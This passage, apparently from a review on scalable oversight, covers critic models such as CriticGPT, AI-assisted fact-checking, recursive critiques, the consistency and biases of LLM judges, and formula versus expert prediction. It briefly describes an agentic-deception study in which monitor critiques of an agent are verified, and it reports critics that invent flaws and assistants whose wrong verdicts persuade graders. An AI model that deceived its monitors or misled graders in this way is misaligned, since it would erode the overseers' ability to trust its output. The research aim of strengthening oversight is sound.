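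The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so reading a critique need not explain the difference. If 6% of all "flawless" answers are bad, and the critic flags a quarter of the answers including all the bad ones, then 24% of the flagged answers are bad. A careful second reviewer might have marked those down without seeing any critique. Some critiques may also have persuaded reviewers to mark down good answers. To measure how much critiques help reviewers see real flaws, researchers would have to give the flagged answers to two groups, show the critiques to only one, and check both groups' verdicts against an independent standard.

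But choosing which answers to recheck is useful in itself. *ACT as Human* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o labeled a set of images, getting about 70% right, and people had time to recheck only 30% of the labels. Rechecking labels at random raised accuracy to 79%, while rechecking those that GPT-4o's own criticism marked as doubtful raised it to 87%. The calculation assumes that people correct every error they recheck, so the gain over random rechecking comes entirely from the critic's choice of labels.

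### A fixed question about a free critique

McAleese and colleagues found that contractors rating the same critiques agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned a bug inserted into the code than on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary low-rated code. They agreed more on this when the code contained an inserted bug and they had a description of it.

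To judge whether a critique is complete, raters must find every serious problem in the code themselves, and two raters will find different ones. Raters also differ on how minor a problem must be to count as a nitpick. But a rater who already knows that the path check accepts similarly named directories only has to check whether the critique includes that point.

The critic's work stays open-ended, since it is not told which bug to look for or where and can report anything it finds. The fixed question therefore removes much of the noise in scoring without restricting what the critic can notice. The inserted bugs may also explain some of the improvement in agreement, since they were more severe than natural ones and may have made good and bad critiques easier to tell apart.

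The known bugs also mattered for training. When GPT-4 rather than people evaluated the critics, those trained only on comparisons for unmodified code did far worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters' disagreement about unmodified code produced a worse reward model. This fits the agreement data, but unmodified code also has fewer severe bugs to learn from, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations. The reward model was trained on overall rankings, not on answers about the known bug. So if rater disagreement is the right explanation, the known bug helped by making an open-ended ranking more consistent.

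But a fixed question about a known bug gives a critique no credit for finding a real one that nobody knew about. Before the researchers added the search, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, it could be less complete than ChatGPT with no special training as a critic. The noisier questions about completeness and overall quality are still worth asking because they can reveal these omissions.

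Most work has no inserted bug, but graders can still answer fixed questions about each claim. In *Counsel* (2026), three LLM judges criticized individual steps taken by AI agents, and people marked whether each criticism pointed to the right place and was accurate. To save time, they reviewed only runs in which a judge had reported an error. Their marks measure false claims well but cannot reveal errors in runs that every judge passed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) automate the check in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, where a monitor's free-form critique counts against an agent only if a fixed verifier finds evidence for it in the record.

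### Finding more flaws and making more false claims

A critic can find more real flaws by making more claims, but more of its claims will then be false. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to mention a given bug, but also to contain nitpicks or invented problems. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. CriticGPT had a lower rate of false and trivial claims than ChatGPT, but human reviewers had a much lower rate than either.

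People who edited CriticGPT's critiques got a better trade-off than any setting of m. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false or trivial claims, though still more than unassisted reviews. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. That division of labor makes sense when checking a claim is easier than finding the flaw. But OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

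How many false claims are acceptable depends on what they cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later code reviewer that OpenAI deployed, and give a formula for the value of showing a comment to a programmer:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The value is positive when

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

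Suppose checking a comment takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another half hour. If the bug would waste ten hours, the comment is worth showing when it has more than about a 10% chance of being correct. If the bug would waste only one hour, the threshold is 67%. A critic should therefore report a suspected security hole on much weaker evidence than it would need to report an unclear variable name. A single limit on false claims for all kinds of flaw would suppress some valuable warnings or let through too many trivial ones.

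OpenAI chose to have the deployed reviewer miss more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That suggests many comments were useful, but the percentage is an imperfect measure of usefulness because people sometimes act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. This would be a particularly bad mistake with a reviewer designed to stay silent when unsure.

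### Choosing between two programs

McAleese and colleagues checked verdicts on hard programming problems against automated tests. They gave contractors pairs of solutions to competition problems, one that had passed the tests and one that had failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution did not significantly improve their accuracy.

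The researchers think the critic was at a disadvantage because they sampled many solutions to find each pair but only one critique per solution. False claims may also do more damage in this task. If the critic finds the real bug in one program but invents a bug in the correct one, the contractor has to work out which is real, and this can cancel the benefit of finding it. The result is weak evidence of what current critics could do, because this critic was an early version without the search and models have improved a lot since 2024. It does show that a critic can be good at finding inserted bugs and still not help people choose the right answer.

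### Persuasive help that is wrong

Fact-checking experiments have measured how much harm an assistant does when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The study concentrated on 280 sentences about which the AI was unsure. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, and people without help were right on 69.3%. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's output.

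| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

The full output helped most when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Evidence alone raised overall accuracy to 73.3%. It probably helped because raters still had to reach their own conclusion, and the search results could include useful quotations even when the AI misread them. The raters were not experts, and the sentences were hard for the AI, so the full output might do better where the AI is more reliable.

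The benefit of evidence disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later round, unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer significantly improved raters' accuracy, and the full output with a confidence score made raters less accurate than those without help. A developer who tests an assistant on new graders could therefore keep using it long after it has started to lower graders' accuracy.

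Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that AI help improved people's accuracy mostly because they accepted correct suggestions. On questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the 37.7% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but only by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

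Xu and colleagues also tried giving people more structure. GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three of the tasks, but not on tasks that involved detecting deception. The researchers think the smaller questions were about the content of the conversations rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. If so, the help failed because even careful answers to those questions could not reveal the deception.

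Showing people arguments for both sides might protect them from a persuasive mistake, but the results are mixed. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually right. Those who first read its arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall. In Jain's experiment, contrasting two full outputs with opposite verdicts avoided the harm but also removed the benefit. Checking facts online does not reliably protect people either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing online research, even when the answers were wrong.

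### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is hard to check, a second critic could criticize it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 people on exam questions. Accuracy on math questions was 66% for people who answered alone, 83% for those who first compared two other people's answers, and 91% for those who also read two critiques of the answers.

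Much of this gain comes from having more people work on each question. Reaching 91% took about as much effort as five separate answers, and a majority vote among five answers was right 82% of the time. On the other four kinds of question, critiques of critiques beat such a vote by only 2 to 5 points. Each set had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points.

When AI wrote the answers and critiques, the critiques sometimes added little. On harder math questions, people's accuracy rose from 44% to 69% when they could read two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, and only to 70% when they could also read two of its critiques. On English questions with a smaller model, critiques raised accuracy from 59% to 67%. The experiment gives some support to the idea that critiques help graders, but much of the help that people credit to critiques may come from reading a second answer.

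### Several graders with one critique

Model graders may also give too much weight to a bad critique. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied whether an LLM judge wrote its critique before or after its verdict. Giving the verdict first produced the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings. They suggest that a weaker judge can anchor on its own inaccurate critique, but they did not test this by planting false critiques.

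When several graders read the same critique, its mistakes can affect all of them. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people used one AI critique to rate a paper submitted to ICLR. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too little evidence for a general conclusion, and nobody knows which ratings were more accurate. But we would expect closer agreement if the critique drew everyone's attention to the same points. Graders could reduce the risk of shared errors by recording a verdict before they read the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an initial decision before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance.

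## LLM judges run twice, with and without written reasoning

An LLM judge often writes a short critique of the work before scoring it. The critique might make the score more accurate, or it might tie the score to whatever the judge happened to write first. Researchers testing this also have to account for scores that can change between two runs even when the work and the instructions stay the same.

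### What changes between two runs

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a number z for every possible next token, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities and draws a token at random:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T).

The developer sets the judge's temperature, T. Suppose a judge compares two programs, and at T = 1 the verdict "A" has a probability of 60% and "B" has 40%. Two runs then agree 52% of the time. At T = 0.6, the probability of "A" rises to 66% and the runs agree 55% of the time. At T = 0.1, it is 98% and they agree 97% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the verdicts more consistent but adds no information about which program is better. If the judge writes its reasoning first, it also samples every word of the reasoning, so two runs can diverge early and end in different verdicts.

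The verdict can also change if somebody rewords the prompt or shows the two programs in the opposite order. A plain rerun does not test for this because it keeps the wording and order the same. Turning off sampling does not remove these effects. Choi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for seven judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models) and changed only small details of the prompt. They measured how widely the estimated quality of texts with the same score varied, then how much this spread changed between versions of the prompt. They accepted a coefficient of variation of up to 10%, and no judge met this limit on every criterion. GPT-4o-mini had 4% for the relevance of summaries but 92% for their factual consistency.

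The order in which a judge sees two answers has a large effect on its verdict when the answers are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 judges compare pairs of answers to 650 questions and showed each pair in both orders. They counted a judge as inconsistent on a pair if its verdict on the two answers changed with their order. The answers in the easy pairs came from six models of very different ability, while both answers in each hard pair came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 14% and 44%.

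Sampling seems to cause very little of this inconsistency. When Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, its inconsistency on hard pairs stayed at about 38%. Sampling at 0.1 adds little randomness, so a developer who reran this judge at that temperature with the answers in a fixed order would see steady verdicts and miss the problem.

People are inconsistent on such pairs too. Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 of the questions, and their verdicts conflicted on 15% of the easy pairs and 33% of the hard ones. A different student saw each order of the answers, so these figures include disagreement between people and are not directly comparable with the judges'.

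The newest judges in these experiments, such as GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.1, came out in August 2025. Stronger models were generally more consistent, so the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better, but the experiments cannot show by how much.

### Three runs of the same prompt

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured the part of the variation that shows up when a judge is simply rerun. Three judges each did two tasks three times, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. One task was to mark summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles, and the other was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or declare a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs and the judges' accuracy on the summaries against human labels. Accuracy weights the two labels equally, so guessing would score 50%.

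| | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 Distill | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, summaries | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Alpha, conversations | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy on summaries, average single run | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy on summaries, majority of three runs | 61.4% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Accuracy on summaries, sampling turned off | 58.4% | 69.3% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the conversations. The conversations may have been hard to tell apart. People who judged them had an alpha of only 0.48, so Qwen3 agreed with itself slightly more than people agreed with one another.

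Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs and found that alpha hardly changed. This is expected because alpha describes the reliability of a single run, and adding runs only makes the estimate more precise. Combining ten runs may still be better than using one.

Majority voting raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. If a judge gives the right verdict on an item with probability p, and the runs are independent, the majority of three runs is right with probability

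p²(3 − 2p).

A majority vote of three runs is right 78% of the time on an item that the judge gets right 70% of the time, but only 22% of the time on one that it gets right 30% of the time. Voting therefore moves each item toward the judge's usual verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. By the Spearman-Brown formula, combining three Llama runs should raise reliability from 0.33 to about 0.59, yet Llama's accuracy rose by only 2.3 points and stayed near the level of guessing. Repeated runs evidently cannot average out most of its errors.

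Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in an average single run with sampling, and for each of the three judges the drop was no larger than the standard deviation between runs. The drop is larger compared with a majority vote, but voting has no effect without sampling because the judge gives the same answer every time.

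### Judges that repeat their mistakes

A judge's scores can agree closely between runs and still be poor. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, locally run models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 short answers written by GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019. Each judge scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 100, using the same written rubric. Nine people also scored the answers.

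| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average score compared with humans | 23 points too high | 10 points too high |
| Correlation on mathematics questions | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Noise can't explain these low correlations. The nine people's combined scores had a reliability of 0.996 and the judges' scores barely changed between runs, so a correlation close to 1 was possible. The two judges' scores also correlated at 0.53 with each other, more than either judge's did with the people's, so the judges evidently shared many errors.

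Tiwari does not report the temperature, and a low setting could account for some of the repetition. The human raters agreed unusually well for this kind of rating, with an average correlation of 0.97 between any two of them. Many of GPT-2's answers were probably so obviously bad that they were easy to score, which makes the LLM judges' results look worse.

Choi and colleagues found a similar gap in judges that rate AI-generated images. The scores had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96 by their measure, higher than for most of the text tasks, but correlations with human ratings were close to zero, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 on text. The image judges were also very sensitive to the prompt edits, so their high reliability means only that one fixed prompt separated the images clearly.

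Researchers can check judgments of code against tests instead of human ratings. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges two programs for the same problem, only one of which had passed its tests. In some prompts, they added notes describing the programs but left the programs unchanged. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B chose the correct program with a neutral prompt and with a note that called the first program a "refined revision" and the second an "unrefined draft".

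| | Correct program first | Correct program second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Note favoring the first program | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |

The note shifted accuracy by about ten points in each direction, but the average hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the note was harmless. Rerunning the judge with the note in place would repeat the bias. The neutral prompt had its own bias, toward the second program.

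The problem extends beyond small open models. A GPT judge's accuracy on a task about software tests fell from 77% to 63% when Zhao and colleagues described the correct answer as having "rich formatting and engaging trivia". Some judges also failed to give a usable verdict. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a coding model, answered in the required format about 99% of the time, but a general-purpose Qwen model did so only about 44% of the time. A consistency rate calculated only from usable verdicts could leave out these failures entirely.

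### The scores a judge could have given

A printed score leaves out much of what the model calculated. Suppose a judge rates two programs from 1 to 9, and just before it writes each score, its probabilities for the possible scores are as follows.

| Score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 10% | 30% | 35% | 25% | 7 | 6.75 |
| Program B | 5% | 15% | 45% | 35% | 7 | 7.10 |

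With sampling turned off, the judge gives both programs a 7, but its mean score is higher for B. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the most likely score with the mean in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically as a judge, on two datasets of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer. The mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

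Nearly all of the mean's advantage over the printed score seems to come from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored answers separately on the larger collection, RewardBench, without giving reasons, its printed scores tied on 17% of the pairs. A tie counts as half right, but the mean picked the better answer in 72% of these cases. That should raise accuracy by 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, and the actual rise was 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, ties were twice as common, and the same calculation predicts a rise of 6.7 points, compared with an actual rise of 7.1. GPT-4o's printed scores still tied on 20% of the pairs when it had 99 possible scores instead of nine.

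Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the judge writes a brief explanation before the score. Writing the explanation first makes the score distribution much narrower. When GPT-4o scored answers separately on RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The narrowing happens because the score depends on the text that precedes it. Imagine that a judge reviews the file-upload function many times. In half of the runs, the explanation mentions the unsafe file name and the score is close to 3. In the other half, it praises the error handling and the score is close to 8. Once one of these explanations is on the page, the other score becomes very unlikely. In general,

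variance of the score = average variance within an explanation + variance between explanations.

If the standard deviation within each explanation is 0.3, a developer who looks at a single run sees only that spread, but the spread over all the explanations the judge might have written is about 2.5. The single run looks confident only because it leaves out the variation between explanations.

When judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. The size of the gain depended on the model and on how the researchers read the score. For separately scored answers on RewardBench, removing the explanation raised average accuracy by 6.5 points with the mean, but only 1.4 with the most likely score. With the mean, GPT-4o gained 0.6 points, while the three smaller judges gained between 6.6 and 10.6. The general advantage of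 leaving out the explanation fits Zhang, Li and colleagues' finding that judges often did best when they gave the verdict first.

The results mostly reversed when judges only had to name the better answer. Without a written explanation, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 63.9% to 59.1%. On the other collection, MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o was again an exception, improving from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but declining slightly on MT-Bench.

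### Judges that skip the explanation

Feng and colleagues came to a more favorable view of reasoning. In their main experiment, the judges explained each verdict before giving it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked for the verdict alone. The table shows the share of pairs on which swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts, for six of the 13 judges and the average across all 13.

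| | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.7% | 16.6% | 41.3% | 43.6% |

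Without explanations, ten of the 13 judges were less consistent on the easy pairs, but only seven were less consistent on the hard pairs. The average changes were small compared with those for individual judges. Qwen3-30B became far less consistent on hard pairs, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini became much more consistent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are built to reason before they write an answer, so asking them to skip the explanation leaves most of that reasoning in place. This may be why Gemini's figures hardly changed. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues varied how much gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, reasoned before answering. Its consistency improved slightly when it reasoned more.

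### Scores, comparisons and averages

These results conflict less than they seem to because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy. Whenever a judge saw two answers together, they showed it both orders and averaged the results, which cancels much of the error caused by order. Feng and colleagues measured that error. Writing an explanation could make a judge less sensitive to order without making it better at recognizing the right answer.

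The format of the judgment explains more. Feng's experiment used only comparisons, and in Wang's study, explanations also helped mostly when judges had to name the better answer. Wang's study found this difference between scoring and comparing with the same models and answers, so it is stronger evidence than a contrast between two papers. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers at once is harder for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of information from the distribution. Asking the model to score both answers in one prompt removed most of the need for an explanation, perhaps because the two scores serve as an intermediate step.

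Scoring answers and comparing them directly can also lead the same judge to different conclusions. On 78% of Feng's easy pairs but only 42% of the hard ones, GPT-5-Chat gave the higher score to the answer it preferred in a direct comparison. Equal scores probably account for some of the mismatch.

Feng and colleagues instead argue that weaker judges need explanations on hard pairs but top models do not. Their figures fit this poorly. GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges on hard pairs, improved without explanations, while GPT-5-Chat got slightly worse. Choi and colleagues' results seem to weaken the theory further. When they asked judges to reason before scoring chatbot replies on five criteria, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B became less sensitive to prompt edits on four of them, but GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash became more sensitive on all five. Reasoning made Qwen3-30B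 less steady when it gave scores, although explanations made it much steadier when it compared responses. The format of the judgment seems to account for this better than the model's strength does, though the two studies measured steadiness differently.

Averaging scores from several explanations might recover some of the performance that judges lose when they write only one. In Wang's study, the judge wrote one explanation for each reasoned score, with sampling turned off. Two of the judges in Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 Distill and Qwen3, reason before they answer, and voting over three runs made them 2.5 and 1.2 points more accurate. A similar gain would erase GPT-4o's small loss from explaining its scores, but not the much larger losses of the smaller judges. A proper test would compare a score given without an explanation to the average of several reasoned scores,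 using the same judge and answers.

The runs probably have to stay separate for averaging to work. Feng and colleagues tried a debate in which copies of one model took roles such as critic and scientist and responded to each other. On hard pairs, Qwen3-4B's inconsistency rose from 39% to 65%. Qwen3-30B's fell from 65% with no explanation to 52% with debate, but it was 41% when the model gave an ordinary explanation. By contrast, panels of three different models that voted independently were slightly more consistent than their best member. The researchers suspect that an early or persuasive mistake in a debate influences everything the other copies write.

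A developer can reasonably start with the judging format. If a judge scores answers one at a time and the provider makes the token probabilities available, the mean score without an explanation is worth testing. If the judge compares answers, the evidence favors keeping the explanation and showing the answers in both orders. Asking for step-by-step reasoning does not reliably reduce variation between runs. When Haldar and Hockenmaier added it to the summary task, alpha barely changed for any of the three judges, including Llama 3.1, which does not normally reason before answering.

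### Checkable questions and matters of taste

Explaining a judgment can also make people worse at it. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts for Consumer Reports magazine had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. The correlation was 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Wilson and Schooler argue that people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be the ones that shaped their preference, and then adjust the preference to match.

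This resembles an LLM judge whose score depends on whatever its explanation happened to mention. But the experiment was small, and the experts' ranking is a debatable standard for a matter of taste. The experiment also measured agreement with experts, not whether the students would rate the jams the same way again.

If LLM judges worked like the students, explanations should help on questions with a checkable answer and do harm on questions of taste. Feng's results by question type allow a rough test. The table counts how many of the 13 judges became less consistent when they stopped explaining their verdicts. It counts tiny and large changes equally, so differences of one or two judges mean little.

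| Type of question | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12 | 4 |
| Safety | 10 | 9 |
| Factual accuracy | 7 | 9 |
| Staying on topic | 7 | 8 |
| Following precise instructions | 6 | 6 |

Mathematics stands out because nearly every judge was more consistent with an explanation on easy pairs, but nine of the 13 were more consistent without one on hard pairs. A possible reason is that the easy pairs often set a right answer against a wrong one, and a judge can tell which is right by working through the problem. The hard pairs came from a single capable model, so both answers may often have been right, leaving the judge to choose on presentation alone. Feng and colleagues did not test this possible reason. Explanations made no clear difference for precise instructions, even though it is also easy to check whether an answer follows them.

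Wang's results fit the idea even less well. RewardBench includes mathematics and programming questions, where working through the answer ought to help most. When judges scored these answers separately and the researchers took the mean, all four judges were more accurate without an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 81.9%. A small model's brief explanation may contain a wrong solution, and the model may then mark down a correct answer for disagreeing with it.

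## Combining evidence by expert judgment or by formula

A judge who has scored several aspects of a case must combine the scores into one verdict. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether people do this better in their heads or by following a fixed rule. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives the example of a dental school applicant. An equation predicts that the applicant will do well, but the dean's committee looks at the same facts and predicts failure. The school can't both admit and reject the applicant, so it needs to know which method is right more often.

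The choice between expert judgment and a formula concerns only the last step of a judgment, combining the evidence. Jack Sawyer made this clearer in 1966 when he classified predictions separately by how people collect the evidence and how they combine it.

| | Combined in the judge's head | Combined by a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from tests or set questions | A committee reads an applicant's test scores and decides | An equation adds up the test scores |
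| Evidence from free observation | A psychiatrist talks to a patient and makes a prognosis | A rule adds up the psychiatrist's ratings of the patient |

A formula can therefore use impressions as well as test scores, provided that somebody records them as ratings.

### Seventy years of comparisons

In 1941, Wittman used ratings in this way to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of the 30 items on her scale were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, while others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Based on the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale predicted the right one of five outcomes for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's predictions influenced the later ratings of outcome,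 which would have inflated the staff's measured accuracy.

Other studies gave the experts extra information. In 1943, Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and high school grades. The counselors saw the same scores and grades, along with personality and interest scores and an eight-page form, and interviewed each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

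Meehl found about 20 such comparisons by 1954, and the formula matched or beat the experts in essentially all of them. Grove and Meehl had 136 by 1996. They counted a method as better if its lead was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won in 64 studies, the experts won in eight, and 64 were roughly tied. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never less. Their training and experience didn't make much difference, and the eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common.

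The meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6–16%, depending on the method of analysis. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later meta-analysis of mental health practitioners also found a small but reliable advantage for statistical models.

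*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from hiring and university admissions. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with later outcomes.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
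| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The 0.44 figure is probably too high. Kuncel and colleagues list each sample's result. Weighting the nine job-performance samples by size gives the reported 0.28 for experts but only about 0.38 for formulas. That would make formulas about a third better than experts, rather than more than 50% better as the paper reports.

Some of the formulas also had an unfair advantage, because researchers fitted the weights to the same people whose performance they were predicting. The paper corrects for this, and with the strictest correction the formula's lead disappears for two of the five outcomes. Formulas that weight every score equally avoid the problem because they have no weights to fit. In the five job-performance samples that used such formulas, the average correlations were 0.33 for the formula and 0.23 for the experts.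 This gap is smaller than the one in the table, but the formula did better in all five samples.

In medicine, the results are more even. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies in which clinicians and statistical models both predicted how patients would fare. Given one patient who later had the outcome and one who did not, the median model assigned the first a higher risk 73% of the time, and the median clinician 71%. Of 124 direct comparisons, 25% favored the model, 28% favored the clinicians, and the rest showed no significant difference. Models estimated the size of the risk more accurately, though only four studies compared this. The evidence is weak because 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

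Doctors in intensive care may even predict deaths better than the standard scoring systems. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies and found that doctors were more accurate during the first 24 hours at distinguishing patients who would die from those who would survive. Doctors can see how a patient is responding to treatment, which a score may not capture. But a doctor who expects a patient to die may also recommend stopping treatment, which would help make the prediction come true.

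### What a formula does differently

The simplest advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Suppose a grader rates programs on three criteria that are unrelated to one another, each with a variance of 1, and the right total is their sum. The totals then have a variance of 3. A grader who combines the ratings by feel might weight the criteria correctly on average but drift a little from case to case, adding random error with a variance of 1. The reliability of the grader's totals, compared with those of the formula, is

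3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75,

and validity falls by a factor of √0.75, or 0.87. If the exact sum would correlate at 0.50 with the number of defects found later, the grader's totals correlate at only 0.43. The formula doesn't remove noise from the three ratings themselves, but it adds none of its own.

Keeping the weights constant matters more than getting them exactly right. Suppose another grader always weights the three criteria 3, 2 and 1 when they should count equally. The totals still correlate at 0.93 with the correct ones, so this grader loses less accuracy than the first, whose weights were right on average. If each pair of criteria correlates at 0.5, as different measures of quality often do, that correlation rises to 0.98.

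A formula fitted to past cases also accounts for how common each outcome is. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of programs with a serious flaw and 20% of those without one, and 5% of all programs have such a flaw. Of every 1,000 programs, 40 have both the flaw and the sign, while 190 have only the sign. A program with the sign therefore has about a 17% chance of being flawed. A person who concentrates on the program in front of them can easily forget that flaws are rare and estimate a much higher chance.

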